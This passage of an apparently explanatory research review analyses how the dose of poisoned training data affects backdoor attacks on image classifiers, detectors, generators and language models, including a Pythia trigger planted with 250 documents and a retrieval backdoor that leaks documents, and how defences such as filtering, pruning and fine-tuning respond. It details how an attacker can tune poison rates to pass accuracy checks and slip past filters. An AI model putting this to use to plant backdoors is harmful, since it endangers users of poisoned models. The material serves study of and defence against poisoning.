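For a training set of fixed size, each increase in poison helped the attacker. In the last column, the CTT drops by almost 20 points as the number of poisoned images doubles from 250 to 500, but the number of clean images also doubles, so the drop doesn't show that the extra poison backfired. With 200 poisoned images in both sets, the CTT was 69.46% among 300 clean images and 46.70% among 800, so a large drop can occur with no change in the poison count. The benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues had the same problem.

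Longer training may be part of the reason. With the same number of passes, 1,000 images give twice as many training steps as 500. When Zhao and Lao raised the learning rate tenfold on the 500-image set, the CTT fell at every poison rate above 10%. They suggest that larger steps also amplify the influence of the clean images, and additional steps could do the same.

More poison can also make an attack less precise. In a second kind of attack, Zhao and Lao wanted the network to misclassify trucks and nothing else. When they gave false labels to all the poisoned images, raising the poison rate from 10% to 50% increased the loss of accuracy on trucks from 2.75 to 18.42 percentage points, but the loss on deer grew from 5.53 to 32.65. At the highest rate, their refined method lowered accuracy on trucks by 51.14 points and on no other class by more than 5.27.

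### Crowded training batches

Souly and colleagues found a different limit on the value of extra poison. They planted the backdoor that switches the model from English to German in Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion weights, resuming training from the halfway point of the original run for 100 steps. Each batch held 1,024 texts. Poisoned batches came at every step, every second step or every fifth step, and 10%, 25% or 50% of their texts (about 102, 256 or 512) were poisoned.

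When the share of poisoned texts in each poisoned batch stayed the same, the attack's success depended on how many poisoned texts the model had seen, regardless of how many clean batches came in between. When that share was higher, the model had to see more poisoned texts before it learned the backdoor, although it needed slightly fewer training steps.

Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data. A batch with a share $\rho$ of poisoned texts has the average gradient

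$$g = \rho\, g_{\text{poison}} + (1-\rho)\, g_{\text{clean}}$$

Raising the poisoned share of a batch from 10% to 50% makes the poisoned part of the gradient five times as large. If this moved the weights five times as far towards the backdoor, one step at 50% would have the same effect as five steps at 10%, and the attack would need the same number of poisoned texts. This may fail for at least two reasons. The gradients for all the texts in a batch are computed on the same version of the model, so none of them reflects the changes made by the others. Language models are also usually trained with methods that adjust the length of each step to the size of recent gradients, so a larger gradient doesn't produce a proportionally longer step.

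Another test in the paper fits this account. Batches made up entirely of poisoned texts produced a high success rate after only four steps, but those steps used 4,096 texts. The result was much the same at three points in Pythia's training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 clean batches.

A fixed number of steps can't be the whole explanation, though, because the size of each step matters too. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments, each batch contained one example, so each poisoned example produced its own step. When Souly and colleagues cut the learning rate to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. It would have stayed at 20 if only the number of steps mattered, and risen to about 320 if only the total distance moved mattered. They didn't test either possibility directly, and they leave the hypothesis to further work.

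Adding poisoned texts to every batch doesn't backfire, because the attack still succeeds sooner even though each text contributes less. Suppose the model needs 20 poisoned steps at a density of 10% and 15 at a density of 50% (invented figures). The sparse attack uses about 2,050 poisoned texts and the dense one 7,680, but the dense attack succeeds five steps earlier. Higher density hurts the attack only if the attacker has a fixed number of texts and packs them into fewer batches. The harm then comes from how the texts are arranged, since their number hasn't changed.

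In a longer experiment of 300 steps with the same model, Souly and colleagues varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, or from about 300 to about 15,000 poisoned texts. Attack success again followed the number of poisoned texts seen, whatever the rate. They report no decline in success at the highest rates.

Training on the fully poisoned batches did lower near-trigger accuracy somewhat, so the backdoor sometimes also reacted to a similar but wrong phrase. Further training on clean text soon restored it to almost 100%. Crowding may be rare outside the laboratory, since Souly and colleagues expect realistic attacks to put few poisoned texts in any one batch.

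### More poison in the linear model

Flynn and colleagues prove a result for the squared loss that could easily pass for backfiring. If the training trigger is weak, a higher poison rate raises trigger alignment, but if it is strong, a higher rate can lower it. In the worked example with two clouds of data points, the direction of the change depends on the sign of

$$6 - 8\phi - \phi^2\alpha^2$$

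where $\phi$ is the poisoned share and $\alpha$ the training trigger strength. For strengths below 2.83, this is positive at every possible poison rate (up to one half, since all the poisoned examples come from one class). Above 2.83, trigger alignment peaks at some rate and then declines. At a strength of 20, the peak is at a poison rate of 11%.

As with stronger triggers, the cause is a smaller shortfall, because the model fits the poisoned examples more closely when there are more of them. At a strength of 20, raising the poison rate from 5% to 40% multiplies the poisoned share by 8 but divides the shortfall by 8.3.

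Attack success still goes up. The next table comes from the worked example's formulas, with a training strength of 20, a test strength of 5 and unlimited data.

| Poison rate | Benign alignment | Trigger alignment | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.496 | 0.0598 | 34.7% |
| 5% | 0.485 | 0.0707 | 39.4% |
| 10% | 0.472 | 0.0718 | 40.7% |
| 20% | 0.442 | 0.0712 | 42.4% |
| 40% | 0.373 | 0.0682 | 46.7% |

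As the poisoning rate rises from 5% to 40%, trigger alignment falls by 4% but benign alignment falls by 23%. The poisoned examples are members of class −1 labelled +1, so they teach the model the trigger but also contradict what it learns about the true classes. An input from class −1 therefore has a less negative score before the trigger is added, and the trigger doesn't have to raise the score as much to change the prediction to +1.

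This holds at every training strength, not only at 20. Let $r = h_v/h_\mu$ be the ratio of trigger alignment to benign alignment. In the worked example, the success rate can be written as

$$S = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha_{\text{test}}\,r - 1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}\right)$$

which always increases with $r$. The slope of $r$ with respect to the poison rate has the same sign as

$$3 - 4\phi + 4\phi^2 + \phi^2\alpha^2$$

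and this is positive for every $\phi$ and $\alpha$. More poison therefore never backfires in this model, even where it lowers trigger alignment.

The calculation leaves out random errors from limited training data, but adding a constant noise floor of 0.05 changes the figures only slightly. Success then rises from 40.3% to 47.1% as the poison rate increases from 5% to 40%. The highest rates are unrealistic. At 40%, four out of five training examples from class −1 have a false label, and 90% of all labels are +1. The example model's score has no constant term. If it had one, training would probably set it to favour +1 in general, which would help the attack further but reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

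Neural networks may behave differently. In a possible case of backfiring, Lin and colleagues trained the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the square patch at poison rates of 5% and 10%. At a test opacity of 0.2, the higher rate helped the attack when the training opacity was 0.2 or 0.3. When the training opacity was 0.5, doubling the poison rate cut the attack's success from 42.71% to 19.57% with no defence in place, whereas in the linear model success would have risen.

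That 23-point drop is weak evidence because each rate is a single figure with no measure of variation, and the study's two results for matched triggers at an opacity of 0.3 differ by far more. Settling the question would require training perhaps 20 networks at each poison rate with a training opacity of 0.5 and comparing the averages.

### When the attacker wants information

In a property inference attack, the attacker tries to learn a fact about a model's training data as a whole, such as what share of a hospital's records come from smokers. *SNAP* (2022) describes one that adds poisoned examples to the data and then examines how confident the trained model is in its answers. One variant tests whether the property occurs in the data at all, and another estimates its exact share. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time at low poison rates.

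In principle, too much poison could defeat an attack of this kind. Suppose an attacker who can see only the model's answers wants to know whether smokers make up 1% or 4% of the records, and adds records of smokers with a false label. Suppose also that the model gives smokers whichever label is more common among them. If the added records equal 2% of the original dataset, the model gives smokers the false label when their true share is 1% and the correct label when it is 4%, so the attacker can infer the share from the answer. At 6%, the model gives the false label in both cases, and at 0.5% it gives the correct label in both, so the attacker can only guess.

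The best dose in this example lies between the two shares that the attacker wants to tell apart. *SNAP* uses confidence scores, which carry more information than the answer alone and so might still differ between the two cases after the answers have become the same. Success above 90% at low poisoning rates shows that a small dose is enough, but not whether success levels off or falls at higher rates.

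## Damage to accuracy on ordinary inputs

A larger dose of poison can raise attack success but still defeat the attacker if it also reduces the model's accuracy, because a backdoor is useful only if somebody uses the model. A developer who notices more mistakes on ordinary inputs may inspect the data, retrain the model or decide not to deploy it. *CIS-BA* warns that a high poison rate may make users more likely to notice the attack, and Souly and colleagues count a backdoor as successful only if it does not significantly degrade the model. An attacker who publishes a poisoned model for others to adopt can tolerate even less accuracy loss, since potential users can pick a better model.

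Some attackers want a model to lose accuracy on ordinary inputs because their goal is to make it useless. Suppose poisoning lowers a spam filter's accuracy from 98% to 70%. A competitor who wanted customers to abandon the filter has succeeded, but a spammer who planted a trigger phrase to get messages through has probably failed, because the company will replace the filter.

A stronger training trigger tends to raise clean accuracy, so the damage comes mainly from the poison rate.

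### False labels with and without a trigger

Poisoned samples can lower accuracy in two ways. Training on their false labels shifts the model's weights away from predicting the correct labels for similar examples, and if they replace correctly labeled examples, the model has fewer of those to learn from.

An experiment by Khan and Abusaqer helps separate these effects. Besides their backdoor, they tested label flipping, which gives randomly chosen training images a random wrong label without changing the images themselves. At a poison rate of 20%, either attack leaves 6,400 of the 8,000 training images unpoisoned. The table shows accuracy on clean test images.

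| Dataset and model | No poison | Backdoor, 20% | Label flipping, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05% | 89.80% | 83.00% |
| MNIST, support vector machine | 84.00% | 82.85% | 79.05% |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75% | 94.25% | 94.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95% | 82.00% | 77.95% |
| Fashion-MNIST, support vector machine | 76.65% | 73.35% | 70.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55% | 84.45% | 84.35% |

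On MNIST, logistic regression lost 7.05 points of accuracy to label flipping but only 0.25 to the backdoor. Both training sets had the same number of correctly labelled examples, so a shortage of them can't explain much of the 7.05 points. The difference comes from the white square that the backdoor adds to every mislabelled image, which lets a model fit the false labels by putting weight on a few corner pixels. With label flipping, a mislabelled 7 looks like any other 7, so the model can fit it only by getting worse at recognising 7s.

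The largest loss under the backdoor was 3.3 points, or 66 of the 2,000 test images, for the support vector machine on Fashion-MNIST. A loss that large is probably real, although the experiment used only one random seed and the same classifier's accuracy on MNIST varied by 1.3 points between poison rates without a clear trend. At a poison rate of 5%, the attack already worked almost every time and the loss was 0.5 points, so the extra poison lowered accuracy and gained the attacker almost nothing.

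A shortage of correct examples matters more at higher poison rates. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports that clean accuracy dropped once the poison rate passed 30% for an attack called WaNet and 40% for one called Dynamic. At a nominal rate of 50%, only 30% of the training samples were still benign under WaNet and 40% under Dynamic, evidently because both attacks also alter samples that don't count as poisoned. These models were trained with the paper's defence, so an undefended model might lose accuracy at a different poison rate.

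### Why a small dose costs so little

A model with spare capacity can learn a backdoor without losing accuracy on ordinary inputs. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) define the memorization capacity of a learning problem as the largest number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a classifier could label in any way while still agreeing with the true classifier on ordinary data. If this number is zero, the model cannot learn a backdoor without losing accuracy on ordinary inputs.

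A backdoor can leave accuracy on ordinary inputs unchanged, even in a linear classifier with only two weights. Suppose each input has two numbers, the second is always zero in ordinary data, and the class depends on the sign of the first. The weights (1, 0) and (1, 2) both classify every ordinary input correctly, because the second weight is always multiplied by zero. If a trigger adds 1 to the second number, the input (−1, 0) becomes (−1, 1). Under the weights (1, 2), its score rises from −1 to +1 and its predicted class changes.

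Manoj and Blum prove that enough poisoned examples lead training to a classifier of this kind, even if they make up a vanishingly small share of the data. The proof assumes that some classifier labels all ordinary data perfectly and that training finds one with no training errors. They also describe a case in which no linear classifier can fit both the clean and the poisoned examples with the required margin, because the trigger is shorter than the distance between the clean data and the class boundary and the weights have to stay small.

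Real inputs usually vary at least a little along the trigger direction, so putting weight on that direction adds noise to the scores of ordinary inputs. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculate the effect for two Gaussian clouds. Their setup is similar to the linear model of Flynn and colleagues, but the score includes a constant term. They prove that at small poison rates, clean accuracy changes only with the square of the rate, so halving the rate cuts the loss in accuracy to about a quarter.

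The loss is so small because two changes nearly cancel. The poisoned samples come from one class, the source, but carry the label of another, the target, so training moves the boundary slightly into the source class's region. The model now misclassifies some source inputs near the boundary, but it correctly classifies about as many target inputs that it used to get wrong, because the two classes are equally common there.

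Flexible models also let an attacker keep the poison rate low. According to Seddik and Seddik, if the poison rate falls by a factor of 100, an attacker needs a trigger 10 times as strong for the same success against a linear model, but only about 3.2 times as strong against a model that learns a feature for the trigger. Both figures are for a trigger that is equally strong in training and testing.

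Large language models seem to have enough capacity to learn a backdoor without losing accuracy on ordinary inputs. Souly and colleagues tested their backdoored Pythia models on a range of standard language benchmarks and found no significant difference from the original. This result is better evidence that the model is intact than their clean-accuracy measure, which only checks whether the model stays in English.

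### The best dose under an accuracy floor

The model of Seddik and Seddik can also show how an accuracy requirement changes the attacker's best dose. In this example, the class centres lie one standard deviation either side of the boundary, and the trigger shifts an input by 5 standard deviations in a perpendicular direction, in both training and testing. The classifier is linear and is trained with squared loss on unlimited data. The figures below follow from these assumptions and do not appear in the paper.

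| Poison rate | Accuracy, source class | Accuracy, target class | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| 1% | 83.1% | 84.8% | 83.9% | 35.8% |
| 5% | 79.6% | 85.8% | 82.7% | 77.5% |
| 10% | 76.0% | 87.1% | 81.6% | 89.7% |
| 15% | 72.2% | 88.9% | 80.5% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 67.3% | 91.0% | 79.1% | 96.3% |
| 25% | 60.3% | 93.5% | 76.9% | 97.9% |

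At a rate of 5%, for example, an ordinary source input has an average score of 0.409 with a standard deviation of 0.495, so the model gets it right with probability $\Phi(0.409/0.495)$, or 79.6%. The trigger lowers the average score by 0.783, to −0.374, so the attack succeeds with probability $\Phi(0.374/0.495)$, or 77.5%.

Judged by attack success alone, the highest poisoning rate is best. The joint measure $J$ equals attack success if clean accuracy is at least $A_{\min}$, and zero otherwise. When $A_{\min}$ is 80%, the best rate in the table is 15%, where $J$ is 94.0%. The backdoor is more reliable at 20% and 25%, but $J$ is zero because the user rejects the model. When $A_{\min}$ is 82%, the best rate is 5%, where $J$ is 77.5%. When it is 83%, only the 1% rate leaves clean accuracy high enough, and the attack then works about a third of the time.

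Without a floor on clean accuracy, the attacker's best strategy would be to poison the whole source class, which is half of the training set. Every training example would then have the target label, so the model would give that label to every input. Attack success would be 100%, but clean accuracy would be only 50%.

The accuracy floor is an assumption. Papers seldom state one, and most report clean accuracy next to attack success and call the loss small or acceptable. A sharp cut-off is also a simplification, because a user measures accuracy on a limited test set that the attacker can't see. With 1,000 test inputs and a floor of 80%, a model with a true accuracy of 80.5% would fail about a third of the time. Multiplying attack success by the chance of passing gives 62% at a poison rate of 15% and 81% at 10%, so this uncertainty lowers the attacker's best poison rate further.

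A user who checks each class separately would also notice the poison sooner. At a poisoning rate of 10%, clean accuracy falls by 2.6 points overall but by 8.1 points in the source class. In the traffic-sign network of Gu and colleagues, a single class also lost more accuracy than the network did overall, but it was the target class, which should gain accuracy under this model.

### High poison rates in larger systems

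The clearest collapse in quality occurred in an image generator. In *Parasite*, the attacker hides a faint picture in an input image, and the generator produces that picture instead of an ordinary variation on the input. The researchers used 20,000 clean images and attacked two generators, Stable Diffusion v1.5 and Realistic Vision v4.0. They measured image quality on ordinary inputs with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and reference images, with lower values being better.

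In the main experiments, the attack succeeded 97.6% to 99.5% of the time. With a picture of a hat as the target, the FID on ordinary images went from 51.2 without the backdoor to 50.1 with it for Stable Diffusion, and from 45.7 to 45.6 for Realistic Vision. Success and FID changed little between a poison rate of 5% and the collapse at 45%, so raising the rate above 5% added a large risk for almost no gain.

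*Parasite* attributes the collapse to severe overfitting once poisoned images are about as numerous as clean ones. Conflict between the two kinds of training example could also be the cause. In a separate test, making the hidden picture very faint also badly damaged ordinary quality, and the researchers suspect that the model could no longer detect it. A model that can't tell poisoned inputs from clean ones is trained to give two different answers to what looks like the same input, and a squared loss pushes it towards a blend of the two. This explains the damage from a faint hidden picture, but not why a detectable one should cause a sudden collapse at 45%.

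Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that the quality of ordinary answers declined more gradually in *RAGLeak*. They studied language models that answer questions using documents retrieved from a database, and planted a backdoor that makes the model leak those documents. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples each of medical dialogue, company email and program code, at poison rates from 1% to 100%. Attack success rose quickly until the poison rate reached 20% to 40%, then improved little. The quality of ordinary answers was mostly stable at low and moderate rates but fell at higher ones, most clearly at 80% and 100% and especially for code.

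Chen and colleagues chose to poison 40% of the fine-tuning examples as a good balance. At that rate, the attack succeeded 58% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the data. Quality scores, on scales where 1 is the best, were within 0.03 of those of unpoisoned models, but a larger model with 8 billion weights fell from 0.92 to 0.87 on email. At 100%, the fine-tuning data contains no ordinary examples, so the model can't learn from it to behave differently when the trigger is absent.

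For object detectors, the damage depends heavily on how the attack changes the labels. *BadDet+* compares attacks that make a detector overlook any object with a blue square on it. An older attack, UBA, gives such objects a box of zero height and width in the training data. A variant, UBA Box, deletes the box instead. The paper's own attack adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the detector recognises a marked object, so the attacker has to control training. Mean average precision (mAP) measures ordinary performance, and is higher when a detector finds objects, names them correctly and places boxes accurately. The results below, on a large set of everyday photographs called COCO, show mAP out of 100 followed by attack success.

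| Detector | mAP, no poison | UBA | UBA Box | Attack with loss penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 39.2 | 37.59, 28.65% | 37.34, 35.13% | 37.99, 96.95% |
| Faster R-CNN | 37.0 | 20.41, 44.36% | 36.55, 39.65% | 36.07, 98.46% |
| DINO | 50.4 | 41.58, 97.89% | 38.01, 97.43% | 44.43, 97.60% |

On Faster R-CNN, UBA reduced the detector's mAP by almost half, while UBA Box reduced it by about 1% and was nearly as successful an attack. The zero-sized boxes therefore probably caused most of the loss. The researchers had noticed that models trained on such boxes tend to produce phantom boxes near objects. On DINO, deleting the boxes did more harm, so neither kind of label is safer for every detector.

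The researchers also varied the poison rate on a set of traffic-sign photographs. For UBA and UBA Box, higher rates increased success modestly but severely reduced mAP. With the loss penalty, success increased steadily as the poison rate rose from 1% to 30% and peaked at rates between 30% and 75%, with only a moderate loss of mAP. These rates aren't comparable with those for image classifiers. In the attack with the loss penalty, each poisoned image contains only one poisoned object, and any others keep their correct labels. For UBA, a rate of 100% means every eligible object is poisoned.

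All three attacks succeeded more than 97% of the time on DINO, so the choice between them depends only on how much accuracy the user requires. The attack with the loss penalty kept 88% of the detector's unpoisoned mAP, which is enough if the user requires 85% but not if the user requires 90%. The other two kept less than 85% and fail both requirements.

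## How larger doses help defences find or remove the backdoor

An accuracy check can lead a user to reject a poisoned model without learning that somebody tampered with the data. A defender who suspects tampering can also search for the poisoned examples or try to remove the backdoor from the trained model. Both tasks can get easier as the dose grows, so extra poison that strengthens an attack on an undefended model may weaken it against a defended one.

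*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 attacks against 16 defences at poison rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%, on four image datasets and four network designs. Its analysis of the poison rate used CIFAR-10 and a variant of ResNet-18. With no defence, attack success mostly rose with the rate. It also rose under some defences, but under others it rose at first and then dropped sharply. The networks are small and a few years old, but the likely reasons for the two patterns aren't specific to them.

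### Clearer groups and faster learning

Some defences filter the training data by finding and deleting poisoned examples before the final training run. Many filters first train a model on the suspect data and examine its internal representation of each image, which is a long list of numbers. Among the images labelled "airplane", those with a trigger usually form a separate group, because the model classifies them by the trigger and the others by their content.

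More poison makes this group stand out. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the images labelled "airplane" carry the trigger, and the trigger shifts their representation by $\Delta$ standard deviations in some direction. The variance in that direction is then

$$1 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta^2$$

compared with 1 if no image has the trigger. With a shift of 4 standard deviations, the variance is 1.16 when 1% of the images carry the trigger and 2.44 when 10% do. A filter called spectral signatures looks for directions with unusual variance, so it has far more to go on in the second case. The separation isn't guaranteed, though. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, confirmed it for a diverse set of attacks but also built attacks that suppress it and get past the filters that depend on it.

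A model also tends to learn poisoned examples sooner when there are more of them. With batches of 128 images, a poison rate of 0.1% puts one poisoned image in about every eighth batch, while a rate of 10% puts about 13 in every batch. Wu and colleagues found that the gradients of poisoned images point in more similar directions than those of clean images, probably because they all push the model towards the same label. At a high poison rate, these gradients add up and strongly influence the model early in training. The loss on poisoned images fell faster at higher poison rates and with stronger triggers, which is one reason samples with strong triggers are easier to filter. The small BadNets patch was an exception, since the model learned it more slowly than the clean images. Wu and colleagues suspect that the random changes made to images during training often damaged the patch.

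Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) uses this difference in speed. It sets aside the 1% of training images that the model learns fastest, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10, and later trains the model to unlearn them. Wu and colleagues tested it on the label-consistent attack, a correct-label attack that uses a patch. At a poison rate of 5%, none of the 500 images was poisoned, so unlearning them could not remove the backdoor. At a rate of 10%, all 500 were poisoned.

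At the lower rate, a random choice of 500 images would have included about 25 poisoned ones. The defence found none, which means that the model learned the poisoned images more slowly than the easiest clean ones. At double the dose, the model learned the poisoned images faster than those clean ones.

The reversal may be partly due to the size of the class, however. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and a correct-label attack poisons only the target class. The benchmark appears to count the rate as a share of the whole training set. If so, a 5% rate puts the patch on half of the target class and a 10% rate puts it on every image, so at 10% the model could learn the class from the patch alone. The jump from 0 to 500 would then come partly from having no clean target images left, and one shouldn't expect the same jump from an attack that uses false labels.

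### Fine-tuning on clean data

A defender can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on a small set of trusted images. Wu and colleagues tested plain fine-tuning and three methods that build on it, each with 2,500 clean images, equal to 5% of the training data. Under all four, attack success tended to rise with the poison rate up to a medium level and then fall sharply.

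Wu and colleagues investigated the reason using the label-consistent attack. They measured the activity of the network's neurons before and after fine-tuning, and found that it changed much more at a poison rate of 10% than at 5%. Before fine-tuning, the model trained at the 5% rate correctly classified 99% of the clean images in the fine-tuning set, compared with 92% for the model trained at the 10% rate. They explain that the model fits clean images very well up to some threshold poison rate and less well beyond it. A model that already classifies the fine-tuning images correctly has little left to learn from them, so its weights hardly change and the backdoor remains.

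The first model misclassified about 25 of the 2,500 images, and the second about 200. Misclassified images produce most of the gradient, so training had far more to correct in the second model.

The exhausted target class could also explain these errors. If accuracy on the other nine classes stayed at 99%, an overall accuracy of 92% would mean only 29% on the target class, roughly what one might expect from a model trained without any unmarked airplanes. Fine-tuning would then supply the missing airplanes, and the model would have to change how it recognises the whole class.

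This can't be the full explanation, because attack success under a fine-tuning defence also fell for BadNets, which uses false labels and leaves plenty of clean target images. In the *Supplementary Material* to the first version of the benchmark (2022), Wu and colleagues report results for neural attention distillation, which fine-tunes one copy of the model and uses it to guide another. Against BadNets, attack success rose and then dropped with VGG-19 and MobileNetV3-Large, but kept rising with DenseNet-161. When the researchers repeated the main comparison with five random seeds, the curves kept their shapes and mostly varied little, so chance is unlikely to have caused the sharp drops. Results for ABL at low poison rates were much less stable.

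The linear model with two clouds of data points can show whether fine-tuning alone would produce a fall. If training continues on clean data with the squared loss, the two alignments change as

$$h_v(t) = h_v(0)\,e^{-t}, \qquad h_\mu(t) = \tfrac12 + \big(h_\mu(0)-\tfrac12\big)\,e^{-2t}$$

where $t$ is the learning rate times the number of steps. Trigger alignment shrinks at the same speed whatever the poison rate was. With a training strength of 20 and a test strength of 5, attack success before fine-tuning rises from 39.4% at a poison rate of 5% to 46.7% at 40%. At $t = 1$, it is about 23% at both rates and everywhere in between.

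The extra poison had helped the attacker mainly by weakening what the model had learned about the true classes, and fine-tuning repairs that damage. The linear model therefore predicts a flat curve after fine-tuning, so something else must cause a sharp fall. The poorer fit to clean images is a reasonable candidate, though the published evidence for it comes from one attack at two doses. A researcher could test it by fixing the poison rate and stopping training early, so that the model fits clean images less well. If Wu and colleagues are right, fine-tuning should then remove more of the backdoor.

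### When more poison gets past the defence

More poison helped the attacker under about as many of the defences. Wu and colleagues found that the attack's success mostly rose with the poison rate under five methods that screen the training data. Two of them, activation clustering and spectral signatures, examine how the model represents each image. Another two alter an image and check how much its representation changes. The fifth trains most of the network without labels, then looks for images whose labels are hard to fit.

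Wu and colleagues explain that a filter is likely to miss more poisoned images when there are more to find. If the attacker inserts $d$ poisoned images and the filter catches a share $c(d)$ of them, the number left in the training set is

$$R(d) = d\,\big(1-c(d)\big)$$

A larger dose backfires against a filter only if the share of poisoned images the filter misses falls by a larger factor than the dose grows. Suppose a filter catches 90% of 500 poisoned images and leaves 50. If it also catches 90% of 5,000, it leaves 500, and the attacker gains from the larger dose. The filter would have to catch 99% of the 5,000 to leave only 50. When the poisoned images form a clearer group, the filter catches a larger share of them, but the increase may not be enough to offset the larger dose.

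The poisoned examples that a filter misses matter because a backdoor may need very few. Souly and colleagues used 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in language models of every size they tested, so a filter that removes most of a large dose can still leave enough for the attack to work.

Higher doses can also make pruning less effective. In pruning, the defender removes neurons that seem to serve the backdoor. One such method, channel Lipschitzness-based pruning, needs no data and removes the parts of the network whose output can change most for a small change in input. Attack success under this defence mostly rose with the poison rate. Wu and colleagues suggest that more neurons take part in the backdoor when the poison rate is higher, so the defender can't remove most of them without reducing accuracy on clean data.

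But another method, adversarial neuron pruning, seems to work better with more poison. It removes neurons whose weights are especially sensitive to small disturbances. Against SIG, a correct-label attack with a wave pattern as its trigger, it removed 328 neurons at a poison rate of 5% and 466 at 10%. After pruning, the poisoned images still clustered together at the lower rate but had dispersed at the higher one. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that a more pronounced backdoor is easier to locate. The neuron count is an imperfect measure because, in the 2022 version's settings, the method stops pruning once clean accuracy has dropped by a set proportion. At 10%, SIG may also have poisoned every image in the target class.

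With two other pruning methods, the effect of the poison rate varied by attack. More poison can therefore involve more neurons in the backdoor and also make each one easier to recognise. Which effect is stronger depends on how the defender chooses what to remove.

### A side branch that learns the backdoor

A defender who controls training can also give the network an easy place to store the backdoor. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* adds a shallow branch of a few layers that runs from the input to the final classifier, alongside the normal deep network. The shallow branch can learn a trigger quickly because a trigger is a simple pattern that always comes with the same label, whereas recognising real objects takes more layers. Extra terms in the training loss push the two branches towards different representations and answers, so that the deep network doesn't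 copy what the shallow one has learned. After training, the defender discards the shallow branch.

Before training, both branches received error signals of about the same size, so the shallow branch had no initial advantage. Within six passes through the data, the signal in the shallow branch was more than 20 times as large as in the deep one for BadNets images, and more than 1,000 times as large for SIG images. For clean images, the ratio stayed near 1.

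A higher poison rate should strengthen this defence, because the shallow branch then learns the trigger faster and leaves less of it for the deep network to learn. The researchers tried poison rates from 1% to 50%, and the defence cut attack success to nearly zero in most cases, including at 50%. For correct-label attacks, they measured the rate as a share of the target class, so 50% of one CIFAR-10 class is 5% of the training set.

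The clearest comparison of two doses used ViT-B/16, a transformer-based image model, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The attacker fine-tuned a clean model on poisoned data.

| Poison rate | Success, no defence | Success, with the defence | Clean accuracy, with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.02% | 1.26% | 81.82% |
| 10% | 97.27% | 0.08% | 81.79% |

This fits the definition of backfiring under a defence, since the larger dose did slightly better without the defence and worse with it. With 1,000 classes, a model without a backdoor would give the attacker's answer about 0.1% of the time, so the attack had no measurable effect left at the higher rate. In practice the attacker had already failed at 1%. On two smaller versions of the same network, a 1% rate didn't plant a backdoor, while a 10% rate planted one that the defence then reduced to below 1% success.

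Very high poisoning rates still reduced clean accuracy somewhat, as with WaNet above 30% and Dynamic above 40%. Clean accuracy was also somewhat low at a rate of 1% for BadNets and a faint overlay called Blend. The researchers explain that such a weak backdoor is hard to tell apart from the easiest parts of the ordinary task, so the shallow branch also learned some of those parts, and discarding the branch removed them.

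The defence also depends on the size of the branch. On CIFAR-10, the WaNet attack succeeded 1.33% of the time when the branch had the standard two layers, but more than 80% when it had one or three. Those tests used a 10% poison rate, so a large dose of poison doesn't guarantee that the branch will capture the backdoor.

### Conspicuous or rare

Whether a larger dose hurts the attacker depends largely on how the defence works. ABL and the side branch rely on the model learning the trigger early and easily, which usually happens more readily with more poisoned examples. Other defences rely on the poison being rare, so they get worse as it becomes common.

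Activation clustering is an example of the second type. According to the 2022 version of *BackdoorBench*, it splits the images with a given label into two groups and treats the smaller one as poisoned. On CIFAR-10, an attack that marks 5% of the training images and falsely labels them as airplanes adds about 2,500 images to about 5,000 genuine airplanes, and the method works if the two groups are distinct. At 10%, the groups are about the same size. At 20%, the marked images outnumber the genuine ones by two to one, so the method would delete the genuine airplanes and keep the marked images.

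The variance formula has the same limit. The product $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ is largest when half of the images carry the trigger, so the two groups are easiest to tell apart when they are equal in size, and a defender can't then use size to identify the poisoned one.

Spectral signatures works only if the poison is both conspicuous and rare. The settings for the 2022 benchmark list an 85th percentile for this filter, which probably means it removes the most suspicious 15% of images in each class. With 50 poisoned images among 5,000 genuine airplanes, it could remove about 750 images, which is enough, but the variance in the example above would be only 1.16, so the filter might pick the wrong ones. With 500 poisoned images, the variance would be 2.32 and the filter could still remove them all. With 5,000, the variance would be 5, but the filter could remove only about 1,500 images, leaving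 at least 3,500 poisoned ones even if it ranked every image perfectly. Raising the dose from 50 to 500 would therefore hurt the attacker, but raising it from 500 to 5,000 would help.
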